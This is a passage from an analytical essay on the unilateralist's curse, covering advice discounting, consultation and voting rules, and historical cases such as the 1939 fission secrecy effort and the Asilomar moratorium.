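| 10 | 76% | 89% | 45% / 12% | 0.4% / 9% |
| 100 | 78% | 98% | 99% / 4% | below 0.1% / 2% |

Groups of three do almost as well as possible. Groups of a hundred nearly always open B, so they find the prize only about half the time, although they would find it 97% of the time if every player used the best threshold. Individual players are cautious, in that they wait for a signal stronger than the 50% that would be enough for somebody who ignored the other players. But their caution hardly changes with group size, so it probably doesn't come from working out what the others' inaction implies.

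Differences between players make the problem worse. In the simulation, players' thresholds have a standard deviation of 13.5 percentage points, so about one player in eight would choose B on a signal weaker than 60%. A group of ten has roughly a 70% chance of including at least one such player. With this spread, a group of ten wrongly opens B more than half the time.

The larger prize raises the fitted threshold by about 4 points. For three players, the threshold rises to 80%, above the best threshold of 74%, and they then miss the prize in B about 27% of the time. For a hundred players, the 4 points make almost no difference. The fit is rough, but the pattern is consistent with the finding that high stakes help mainly when few people can act.

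### Why people avoid sole responsibility

Other research also finds that people dislike deciding when others will bear the consequences. *Deciding for others alters metacognition, leading to responsibility aversion* reports that people are less confident in their decisions when they are responsible for someone else. Earlier studies found that such responsibility makes people more likely to hand the decision over. *A Theory of Causal Responsibility Attribution* starts from the related observation that people often want to be responsible for good events but not bad ones.

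This reluctance partly offsets the curse, but it is an unreliable safeguard because it depends on how much blame people expect, which may have little to do with how much their peers know. A director may reject a good campaign if she could lose her job over its failure, or approve a bad one if nobody would hold her responsible.

Consultation may also weaken the reluctance by giving the organisation someone to share the blame with. *Regret, blame, and division of responsibility in games* (Vravosinos, 2023) found that players regretted their own choice less when they could blame another player for not making a better one. If a campaign fails after five peers have read the plan, its director can say that none of them spotted the problem.

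Deciding with someone else can weaken other kinds of restraint too. In an experiment described by Boston College, people could cheat in a raffle by giving themselves extra tickets. Of those who decided with a partner, 73% cheated, compared with 54% of those who decided alone. The result is a reason not to assume that involving someone else always makes people more careful, although cheating in a raffle is very different from misjudging a campaign, and the partners decided jointly instead of giving advice.

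The main finding of *Kicking Yourself* (2025) is that going against their own inclinations makes people feel more in control and more culpable. However, people who compare the options side by side expect to feel less culpable if something goes wrong after they have followed someone else's opinion. A director who wanted to campaign but held back on her peers' advice might therefore blame herself more for a missed opportunity than she expected.

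### What the scenarios leave out

The professionals in these studies were not making real decisions for their organisations. A doctor answering a scenario has no colleagues waiting to start work, no donors who have paid for the plan and no rival that might act first, and any of these could make a real organisation less cautious. A real organisation may also have lawyers, a board and a reputation to protect, which could make it more cautious. We therefore cannot use these experiments to estimate how often organisations take harmful actions alone.

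Players in the box game also know how many others could act, how strong their own signal is and that everyone wants the same prize. Organisations rarely have this information, and may not even know whether anybody else has considered their plan. But they can consult their peers, while a player who decides privately cannot ask the others about their signals.

Even so, the experiments are good evidence that experience and good intentions are not enough to prevent the unilateralist's curse. Participants usually acted too often, even though the studies included people whose jobs involve serious decisions.

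### How far people move towards an adviser

If people act too readily on their own information, asking others should help, provided they use the answers. Psychologists test whether they do by asking somebody for an estimate, showing them another person's estimate and then letting them revise their own. Suppose a manager expects a campaign to cost £400,000, an adviser says £500,000, and the manager revises the estimate to £430,000. The manager has moved 30% of the way towards the adviser's estimate.

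weight given to the advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

In *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) found that people gave their own opinion considerably more weight than an adviser's. A common summary of such experiments is that people give about 70% of the weight to their own opinion and 30% to the adviser's, though the split varies with the task and adviser. Giving others' judgements less weight than their reliability warrants is called egocentric discounting.

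Yaniv and Kleinberger argue that people discount advice because they know the reasons for their own opinion but not for the adviser's. The manager remembers the printer's quotation and last year's salary bill, but sees only a number from the adviser. If this is right, asking peers for written reasons should reduce the discounting as well as expose mistakes.

Moving only 30% of the way towards an adviser's estimate is a mistake only if the adviser is reliable and independent enough to justify moving further. If the adviser is as accurate as the person being advised and their errors are independent, the right weight for the adviser's estimate is 50%.

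Giving one such adviser too little weight reduces accuracy only slightly. If each person's estimate has a typical error of 1, averaging the two equally reduces the error to 0.71, and weighting them 70–30 reduces it to 0.76. Someone who gives their own estimate 70% of the weight still gets most of the benefit, so the habit may never cause a failure bad enough to notice.

### When to average and when to choose

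In *Strategies for Revising Judgment*, Soll and Larrick (2009) showed that the average weight people give to advice can be misleading, because many people keep their first estimate while others settle near the midpoint between it and the advice. If 40% of people ignore the advice and 60% move halfway, the average weight is 30%, although nobody gave the advice that weight.

People who keep their own estimate after hearing another person's are in effect choosing one estimate instead of averaging the two. Choosing can be right when one judge is much better and it is clear which one. Otherwise averaging is safer, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel.

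Suppose two judges make independent errors, and the worse judge's typical error is r times the better judge's. If the better judge's error variance is 1, the average of their estimates has an error variance of (1 + r²)/4, which is below 1 whenever r is less than √3, or about 1.73. In that range, averaging beats relying on the better judge alone, even for somebody who knows which one that is.

If the worse judge's typical error is twice as large, relying on the better judge is best, but only for somebody who can identify that judge. The average has an error variance of 1.25. Choosing gives a variance of 1 when the choice is right and 4 when it is wrong, so it beats averaging only if the choice is right at least 92% of the time. An organisation that has no record of its peers' past judgements, and is also one of the two judges, will rarely be that reliable. (Weighting the two by their accuracy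 would do better than either method, but it requires knowing r.)

Most advice-taking experiments study individuals who answer questions with known answers. There is much less evidence on organisations or professional teams. A team could discount advice more than an individual does because its members have already persuaded each other. It could also discount advice less, because one of its members may agree with the adviser. The team's estimate may also pass through several people before anyone decides. Applying the 70% figure to an organisation is therefore a plausible assumption rather than a measured result.

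### How much of the curse remains after a consultation

Suppose the action in the five-organisation example is harmful, with V = −1. All five organisations exchange their readings honestly, but each gives its own reading 70% of the weight and divides the other 30% equally among the other four. Each organisation acts if its weighted average is positive.

Each organisation's weighted average is −1 plus a random error with a variance of

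0.7² + 4 × 0.075² = 0.5125

The standard deviation is about 0.72, so each organisation has about an 8% chance of acting, compared with 16% if it asked nobody. The five weighted averages combine the same readings in different proportions, so their errors have a correlation of about 0.24. With that correlation, the chance that at least one organisation acts is about 30%. The table gives the result for other weights.

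| Weight each organisation gives its own reading | Chance that at least one takes the harmful action |
|---|---|
| 100% (no consultation) | 58% |
| 80% | 40% |
| 70% | 30% |
| 60% | 20% |
| 50% | 12% |
| 20% (full pooling) | 1.3% |

Discounting advice does far more harm here than it did with one adviser, because organisations that give their own estimate 70% of the weight still reach five different estimates, and the highest one determines whether anyone acts. But they hardly ever miss a good action, since with V = +1 all five would hold back in less than 0.1% of cases, compared with 1.3% under full pooling.

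The experiments with single advisers do not show whether people who hear four answers would still keep 70% of the weight for their own. An organisation might instead discount each peer separately, giving each one 30 points of weight for every 70 it gives itself. With four peers, its own share would then be 70/190, or 37%, and the chance that at least one of the five acts would fall to about 5%. The 30% figure applies to an organisation that treats the four replies as one outside opinion. The simplest way to avoid combining them like this is to list each reading separately, including the organisation's own, before averaging.

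It is also dangerous when some people average and others ignore advice. Suppose that each of five organisations has a 40% chance of relying only on its own reading and a 60% chance of using the full average. Most of them then use the answers correctly, but the chance that at least one takes the harmful action is still about 28%. Even if exactly one ignores its peers, the chance is about 16%. The risk depends most on the organisation least willing to listen, just as it depends most on the most optimistic one when nobody consults.

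Consultation can also lose its benefit if organisations become less cautious because they no longer fear sole responsibility. Suppose that the five organisations, when deciding alone, act only on readings above +0.5. At least one of them then takes the harmful action 29% of the time. Now suppose they exchange readings, and each gives its own reading 70% of the weight. If they feel safe enough to act on any positive result, the chance is 30%. If they keep the +0.5 threshold, it is 8%.

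### Signs that the answers are not being used

The clearest sign that an organisation has mostly made its decision before asking for advice is that it has already hired the campaign staff and booked the launch. Its questions often show this too. If it asks "How could we improve the campaign?", peers can offer useful corrections but have no natural way to say that the campaign should not happen.

Another is a record that shows no change in the organisation's estimate. Unless the organisation wrote down its first estimate, nobody can tell whether the replies made a difference or calculate how much weight it gave them. For example, the organisation with a reading of +1.2 should drop its plan when its four peers' readings average −0.45. If it keeps 70% of the weight for its own reading, the result is +0.71 and it goes ahead, perhaps sincerely believing that it has listened to everybody. It has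 moved 30% of the way towards its peers' average, when four equally reliable and independent peers would justify moving 80%.

One small change in an organisation's estimate after consulting peers proves little, because the peers may have agreed with it. Several in a row are more suspicious. If an organisation asks four independent peers and uses the pooling formula, its estimate should move by about 0.46 on average. The chance of it moving by less than 0.05 is only 7%, and the chance of that happening in three separate consultations is well below 1 in 1,000. If the peers share errors, the estimate should move less. At ρ = 0.5, the average movement is about 0.28, and the chance of moving by less than 0.05 is 11%.

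The organisation can also compare how it treats favourable and unfavourable replies. If it asks a critic for the source of every figure but accepts a supporter's praise without question, it will find more mistakes in the objections than in the support, even if both contain the same number. It would avoid this by having both checked in the same way, ideally by someone who doesn't know which answer it wants.

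### Writing down beforehand what would change the decision

An organisation can guard against discounting its peers' advice by deciding, before it reads any replies, which answers would make it drop the plan. It then can't change that standard after seeing who disagrees.

In the example, the organisation's reading is +1.2 and the prior has a mean of zero, so the pooled estimate becomes negative if the four peers' readings add up to less than −1.2, an average below −0.3. The organisation should therefore write that it will hold back if the peers' average is below −0.3. The replies average −0.45, so it should hold back, even if each objection seems unconvincing on its own.

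If no plausible set of replies would change the decision, the organisation should not present its request as a consultation. It can still ask for help with the details, but it should tell its peers that the decision is final so they can choose how much time to spend on it.

For the digital minds campaign, the organisation could write a note like this before it opens the replies to its letter:

> 18 March. We score starting this year at +3, on the scale from −10 to +10. We have asked five organisations and expect them to be about as reliable as we are. If their scores average below −0.6, the average of all six will be negative and we will wait. We will also wait if anyone shows us that the committee chair would respond by blocking the current bill. If we learn that two replies rely on the same source, we will count them as one. If we depart from this note, we will record the new fact that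 changed our minds and send it to the people who replied.

The last sentence matters because the organisation cannot foresee every good reason to change its mind. A peer might give the plan a low score only because it misread the budget, and the organisation can legitimately set that score aside once the mistake is corrected. It should not set a score aside because it still finds its own case more convincing, since it already held that view when it wrote the note. Giving a copy of the note to somebody outside the project makes the note harder to rewrite later.

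The conditions for stopping also have to be ones that a bad plan would probably trigger. If an organisation promises to stop only when all four peers oppose the action, the rule will still let it go ahead with a harmful action (V = −1) about half the time, because at least one peer will approve that often. A rule based on the average is much harder for one mistaken supporter to defeat.

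## Who decides after the peers have answered

Careful consultation gives an organisation a better estimate, but it does not stop another organisation from acting on a worse one. If five organisations could each launch the same campaign, all five have to use the answers well. They can each decide alone or agree on a way to decide together, such as a majority vote, an institution they all obey, or a bargain.

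### Comparing the decision rules

The table compares six rules for the five-organisation example, assuming that everyone follows the rule and that errors are independent.

| How the five decide | Harmful action taken (V = −1) | Good action missed (V = +1) |
|---|---|---|
| Each acts on its own reading | 58% | 0.01% |
| Each consults, but gives its own reading 70% of the weight | 30% | below 0.1% |
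| One named organisation decides from its own reading | 16% | 16% |
| Majority vote, each voting on its own reading | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| All act on the average reading | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Any one organisation can veto | 0.01% | 58% |

For a majority to approve the harmful action, at least three of the five must misjudge it, and each has a 15.9% chance of doing so. The chance of three, four or five mistakes is

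10 × 0.159³ × 0.841² + 5 × 0.159⁴ × 0.841 + 0.159⁵ = 0.031

The average does better than the vote because a vote treats readings of +0.1 and +1.2 alike. A vote also ignores expertise. With the earlier readings of +1.2, −0.4, −0.9, +0.1 and −0.6, the plan loses by three votes to two, which agrees with the pooled estimate of −0.1. If the organisation with the reading of +1.2 is an expert whose typical error is half the others', the pooled estimate rises to +0.33, but the plan still loses the vote.

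A vote is safer than an average when some answers are unreliable. Suppose four organisations have readings of +0.6, +0.4, +0.3 and +0.2, and a fifth reports −3 because it wants to stop the plan. The average falls to −0.3, but the plan still wins a vote four to one. Bostrom and colleagues explain that a majority vote in effect uses the median estimate, so extreme estimates have little influence. A vote also limits the damage from an organisation that discounts the others' advice, because it has only one vote.

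Naming one organisation in advance to make the decision removes the bias towards action, even if the choice of organisation is arbitrary. Bostrom and colleagues give the deliberately odd example of letting the tallest person decide. They point out that the rule would not catch that person's mistakes and that few people would accept it. Consultation reduces the mistakes. If the named organisation asks the other four for their readings and acts on the average, it takes the harmful action 1.3% of the time instead of 16%. The arrangement still depends on the others accepting its decision.

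### Complying without agreeing

Bostrom and colleagues' slogan for moral deference, "comply in action, defy in thought", separates what an organisation does from what it believes. If the tenth advocacy organisation loses a vote on the digital minds campaign by nine to one, it does not launch the campaign, but it does not have to say that it now thinks the campaign is a bad idea. It can publish its reasons, look for better evidence and ask for another vote if it finds any.

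A majority vote produces far fewer harmful actions than separate decisions, and an organisation can see this before it knows which side of a particular dispute it will be on. This gives it a reason to defer even if it believes it has a duty to do what it thinks best. Bostrom and colleagues argue that people with different moral theories can accept deference on such grounds. Some would regard it as a moral principle in its own right, and others as a practical guide to doing more good.

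They suggest three rules that a group could combine. The first is to obey existing laws or customs if doing so would prevent the curse. These laws and customs already have support, but they may favour one side, and national laws are a poor remedy for an international problem. If 20 countries each set their own rules for cooling the planet, the country that likes the idea most will probably allow it.

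The second rule is to hold a majority vote, obey the result and encourage others to obey it. The third rule, for when a vote is impossible, is to act only if a majority would probably have voted in favour. This works less well when organisations overestimate how many others agree with them, but it still helps if the most optimistic ones realise that they are unusually optimistic. An organisation that has consulted its peers hardly needs to guess what the majority thinks, because it can count their replies.

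### Who gets a vote

Bostrom and colleagues' voting rules give a vote to everyone who could take the action and nobody else. This group is often easy to identify, but it may not be the best judge. In the earlier example, 100 organisations considered running harmful national campaigns, and only the 16 with favourable readings developed the means to run one. A vote among those 16 would approve a campaign unanimously, while a vote among all 100 would reject it by 84 to 16.

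There is also a moral case for a wider vote. Bostrom and colleagues imagine three actors who could take an action. Two support it, but almost all of the millions of people it would affect oppose it. It seems wrong for two actors to outvote millions, though Bostrom and colleagues leave open who should vote.

The two arguments support giving experts and affected people different roles. People who would be affected know what the result would be worth to them, but they may not know how likely it is. A group could ask experts to predict the effects and give the affected people a say in whether those effects are acceptable. This will not always be possible, because outsiders cannot judge whether to release a secret unless somebody tells them what it is, and digital minds that do not yet exist cannot vote on a campaign meant to protect them.

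The group should agree on who votes before anyone knows the answers. In the three-to-two vote above, replacing one opponent with a supporter would reverse the result, and an organisation that already knows everyone's opinion can easily find a reason to make that change.

It is harder to decide whether to include an organisation that will not obey a vote it loses. Bostrom and colleagues describe five countries that could each carry out a geoengineering project. Four agree to obey a majority vote, but the fifth wants to vote and will go ahead whatever the result. They suggest that including the fifth may be unfair, because it would influence the others' decisions without giving up its own freedom. Excluding it might also encourage countries to agree to obey such votes.

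In the five-organisation example, one such holdout raises the chance of the harmful action from 3.1% to 17%, still well below the 58% when nobody accepts a vote. Excluding the holdout from the vote does not change the 17%, provided that the other four still need three votes in favour. If the holdout supports the action, it will act anyway, and if it opposes the action, its vote does not count towards the three. The reasons to exclude it are therefore fairness and incentives. The others should still ask for its assessment, because it may know something they do not.

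### Bargaining with an organisation that wants to go ahead

Bargaining can sometimes persuade a holdout to cooperate. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* describes two methods. The other organisations can make the alternative more attractive, for example by offering to pay for a small local trial if the holdout postpones its national campaign. They can also offer to support something else the holdout values in return for giving up the campaign.

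In the post's example, one organisation wants to start an AI rights movement and another wants to lobby Congress. Each thinks the other's plan would interfere with its own, and they would each prefer patient technical work to having both plans go ahead at once. The table adds invented values to show how a deal could help.

| What happens | Value according to the first organisation | Value according to the second organisation |
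|---|---|---|
| Movement only | +5 | −1 |
| Lobbying only | −1 | +5 |
| Patient technical work | +2 | +2 |
| Both plans at once | −4 | −4 |

If both organisations go ahead, each expects −4, but if they agree to wait, each expects +2. The agreement is fragile because either would prefer to launch its own plan while the other waits. They need a way to check that both are keeping it, such as telling each other before they hire campaign staff.

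A bargain does not show which organisation was right, because two organisations can agree to drop a good plan as easily as a bad one. An organisation can also threaten to act just to win concessions. Bargaining is most useful after an exchange of evidence has failed to settle the disagreement.

### Why one objection should not be a veto

Bostrom and colleagues use a Norse myth to illustrate the opposite of the unilateralist's curse, an error in which one refusal is enough to prevent something good. In the myth, the goddess Hel promises to release the god Baldr from the underworld if everything in the world weeps for him. Everything does except one giantess, so Baldr has to stay.

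If any of the five organisations can veto an action with V = +1, they block it 58% of the time. The chance of a block rises with the number of organisations, just as the chance that someone takes a harmful action does when each can act alone. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* treats unilateral action and unanimous consent as two ends of a spectrum. The next table shows the steps between them for five organisations that vote on their own readings.

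| Votes needed to act | Harmful action taken (V = −1) | Good action missed (V = +1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 18% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 18% |
| 5 | 0.01% | 58% |

Requiring more votes makes sense when a harmful action would be much worse than a missed opportunity. Suppose the action is equally likely to be good or bad, and each of five organisations judges it correctly 84% of the time. Requiring four votes is then better than requiring three if wrongly acting is more than about 5 times as bad as wrongly holding back. Requiring all five is better than requiring four only if wrongly acting is more than about 150 times as bad. Few political campaigns are that dangerous, though the release of an engineered virus might be.

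A consultation can unintentionally become a system of vetoes if an organisation waits until all its peers are comfortable with a plan, or drops the plan after one angry reply. An organisation should expect objections even to good plans. If it asks four peers about an action with V = +1, there is a 50% chance that at least one will assess it unfavourably.

An objection can still be decisive because of what it contains. If one peer shows that a campaign would break the law, the organisation should stop even if the other three approve. Any peer could have supplied that fact, and the others can check it. If a peer says only that it is strongly opposed, the organisation should count that as one unfavourable judgement.

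### The physicists who tried to keep a secret

The attempt to keep nuclear research from Nazi Germany in 1939 shows how consultation can fail when the peers are not bound by it. In January, physicists in New York learned that a uranium atom can split when a neutron hits it. If each split released more than one new neutron, a chain reaction might be possible, and perhaps a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, wanted scientists outside the dictatorships to keep their results private, but any laboratory with the results could publish them.

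Szilard's first approach to the French physicist Frédéric Joliot (later Joliot-Curie) was vague. In his surviving letter of 2 February, he described the letter as "merely a precaution". He wrote that he and his colleagues were discussing whether to prevent publication but had reached no definite conclusions, and that he would send a cable if they did. In *The Intellectual Migration*, he later recalled having written that nobody should publish if experiments showed that uranium released neutrons, but the letter did not ask for this.

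The historian Spencer Weart writes in *Scientists with a secret* that no cable arrived for weeks, and Joliot's team assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea. In March they published their finding that splitting uranium releases neutrons.

Szilard and Edward Teller tried to persuade Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to delay publishing the Columbia group's results. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality. After a long discussion he agreed to follow the majority, though he still objected to the delay, and he asked the *Physical Review* to hold the papers.

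On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a proposal to the French team. Scientists would send their papers to journals as usual, to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts. The British physicists Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft promised their support, and a group in Washington agreed to withhold future papers. Niels Bohr, who was visiting from Denmark, doubted that secrecy would work but went along with the plan.

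Joliot's team replied that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late, because a news service had already reported the Washington group's work. Szilard explained that this work concerned a harmless side effect. Joliot answered that he had considered the question and wanted to publish now. His team's next paper estimated that each split released between three and four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). The paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Columbia then gave up on secrecy and published too. Weart writes that the French results prompted officially supported nuclear research in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

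The French had several reasons to refuse. Joliot believed in open science, and his team feared that rivals would publish first and leave it struggling to raise money for nuclear power. As far as the team knew, only two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group supported the plan. Weart suggests that a letter from Fermi or Bohr might have made the plan more convincing.

Joliot gave another reason in a letter of 19 April. He accepted an agreement in principle, but thought it could work only if it covered every laboratory likely to study the question. This concern is serious, because if ten laboratories each have a 90% chance of keeping a promise, the chance that all ten keep it is only 35%. But Joliot probably overestimated the number of rivals. When his team made its first measurement, only the Columbia group was doing a similar experiment.

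Historians differ on how much the refusal mattered. Weart thinks the plan came "within an inch of success". Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, point out that the possibility of a bomb was common knowledge in 1939, although nuclear physicists thought it too distant to examine carefully. Secrecy could therefore have hidden the measurements but not the idea. In Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, the historian credits the campaign with only modest success. He considers it important mainly because it led to the first serious system for reviewing physics papers for security.

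That system worked better because it did not depend on every laboratory keeping a promise. In June 1940 Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, asked American journal editors to send papers on fission to his committee before printing them. The editors agreed, and within weeks the committee controlled what American scientists published about it. The committee approved harmless papers and withheld the rest, which Breit expected to publish eventually with their original dates. The war also helped. Ernest Lawrence, a leading physicist at Berkeley, told Breit he would have opposed such a plan six months earlier.

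Even late and incomplete restraint may have been valuable. Shortly before Breit's plan, a senior colleague at Columbia asked Fermi to withhold a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it suitable for a nuclear reactor. German scientists later reached the opposite conclusion by mistake and gave up on carbon. Weart thinks publishing the measurement might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

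### The pause in recombinant DNA research

Biologists had more success. Recombinant DNA techniques join genetic material from different organisms, and some researchers feared that the results might be dangerous. In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to a moratorium until scientists could discuss the risks. Bostrom and colleagues report that it lasted until the Asilomar conference of February 1975, where participants broadly agreed on guidelines for continuing the research.

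The biologists' proposal was easier to accept than Szilard's plan because their pause would end in a meeting. Szilard's plan required physicists to wait until it was certain that publication would do no harm, which might have taken years. A breach of the biologists' pause would also have done less damage to the agreement, because one forbidden experiment would not have made the other laboratories' restraint pointless, whereas one published measurement could reveal the physicists' secret to everyone.

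The guidelines were also more flexible than a veto. They set conditions under which research could go ahead, so scientists did not need everyone's consent for each experiment.

Asilomar also illustrates the dispute over who should vote. Critics have long objected that researchers set the rules for their own work while the public had little say. The researchers understood the experiments best, but they also had the most to gain from continuing them. The moratorium showed that scientists can keep such an agreement, but not how much harm they avoided, because nobody knows what would have happened without it.

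### When the peers would have been wrong

The main objection to deference, which Bostrom and colleagues raise themselves, is that historically much progress came from people who did what most of their peers would probably have opposed. Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers is one example.

The objection can hold even if mavericks are usually wrong. Suppose 100 people ignore their peers' advice. Ninety-five of them fail, each doing 1 unit of harm, and five succeed, each doing 50 units of good. The peers were right 95% of the time, but the world is 155 units better off than if everyone had listened to them. If everyone had listened, the loss would also have gone unnoticed, because nobody would have seen the five successes.

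In Ellsberg's case, everyone able to leak the Pentagon Papers had a security clearance, and a government is unlikely to give clearance to people it expects to leak secrets. A vote among them would have been limited to people chosen partly for their loyalty to the government whose secrets were at issue.

Bostrom and colleagues' first reply is that people may remember successful mavericks better than failed ones. This is plausible, but a few great successes can outweigh many forgotten failures. Without a fair count of both, neither side can show whether independent action has done more good than harm.

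Their second reply is that Ellsberg could have considered a wider group of judges, such as the public. This helps with the problem of security clearances, but it is risky as a general rule. The public had not read the papers, so Ellsberg would have had to guess how people would vote if they had. Almost anyone who wants to act alone can imagine a large group that would approve.

The third reply is that the curse may have usefully offset past pressure to conform. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that this pressure has weakened in science since the Enlightenment, because scientists now win prizes for originality. If so, the curse may have become more dangerous there. They accept that deference would make matters worse in groups that are still too reluctant to act. For example, an employee who could lose their job for criticising a product may need encouragement to speak up more than advice to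 defer.

Critics answer that a general rule of deference would also damage the judgements that make consultation useful. People who expect dissent to get them into trouble may stop forming independent views or stop reporting them. In the earlier example of 15 organisations that are each right 75% of the time, an independent majority is wrong less than 2% of the time. If 12 of them adopt the majority view of the first three, the result is wrong about 16% of the time, even though at least 14 of the 15 agree.

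The slogan "comply in action, defy in thought" answers part of this criticism, because people who follow it keep their own views. But it works only if they can express those views safely, so a group that wants honest answers should not punish an organisation for arguing in favour of an action the group has rejected. Even then, if nobody ever acts on a minority view, the group may never find out that the minority was right.

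### When different attempts are useful

How serious that drawback is depends on whether the organisations face one shared, irreversible act or a search in which they can try different things. *The Shared Discovery Paradox* (Nakajima, 2026) analyses a simple search in which one of 16 boxes contains a prize and eight people can each open one box. Each person receives a private clue that has a 20% chance of naming the right box.

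If everyone follows their own clue, somebody finds the prize 83% of the time. If they share their clues and all open the box that looks best, the chance falls to 38%, although that box is more likely to be right than one chosen from a single clue. Opening eight different boxes without any clues would do better, at 50%. The best method is to share the clues and assign one person to each of the eight most likely boxes, which finds the prize 86% of the time.

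In this model, if just one of the eight follows the group's favourite instead of their own clue, the chance of finding the prize falls from 83% to 79%.

In Nakajima's toy model, opening a wrong box does no damage, and adding damage can reverse the result. People open about 5.3 different wrong boxes on average when they follow their own clues, compared with 0.6 when they all open the favourite. If each wrong box does damage worth more than about a tenth of the prize, it is better for everyone to open the favourite than to follow their own clues. In a unilateralist situation, a single wrong action can do more damage than the prize is worth.

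The same change can reverse the result for the 100 mavericks. If one of the 95 failures does 500 units of harm instead of 1, the mavericks together leave the world 344 units worse off. The objection from history is therefore strongest where failures are small and people can abandon them, as with Armstrong's entrepreneurs, most of whom lose only their own and their investors' money. It is much weaker for someone who wants to release a dangerous virus.

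Consultation is useful whether or not one organisation's action commits the others, but organisations should use the answers differently in each case. Ten advocacy groups looking for the best way to interest local officials in digital minds can compare their evidence and then each try a different method. If the question is whether to make the subject a national controversy, they need a joint decision, because the first group to act decides for all of them.

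One project can contain both kinds of choice. Under Szilard's plan, each laboratory could keep doing its own experiments and share the results with the others. The scientists had to agree only on publication, the one step that nobody could undo.
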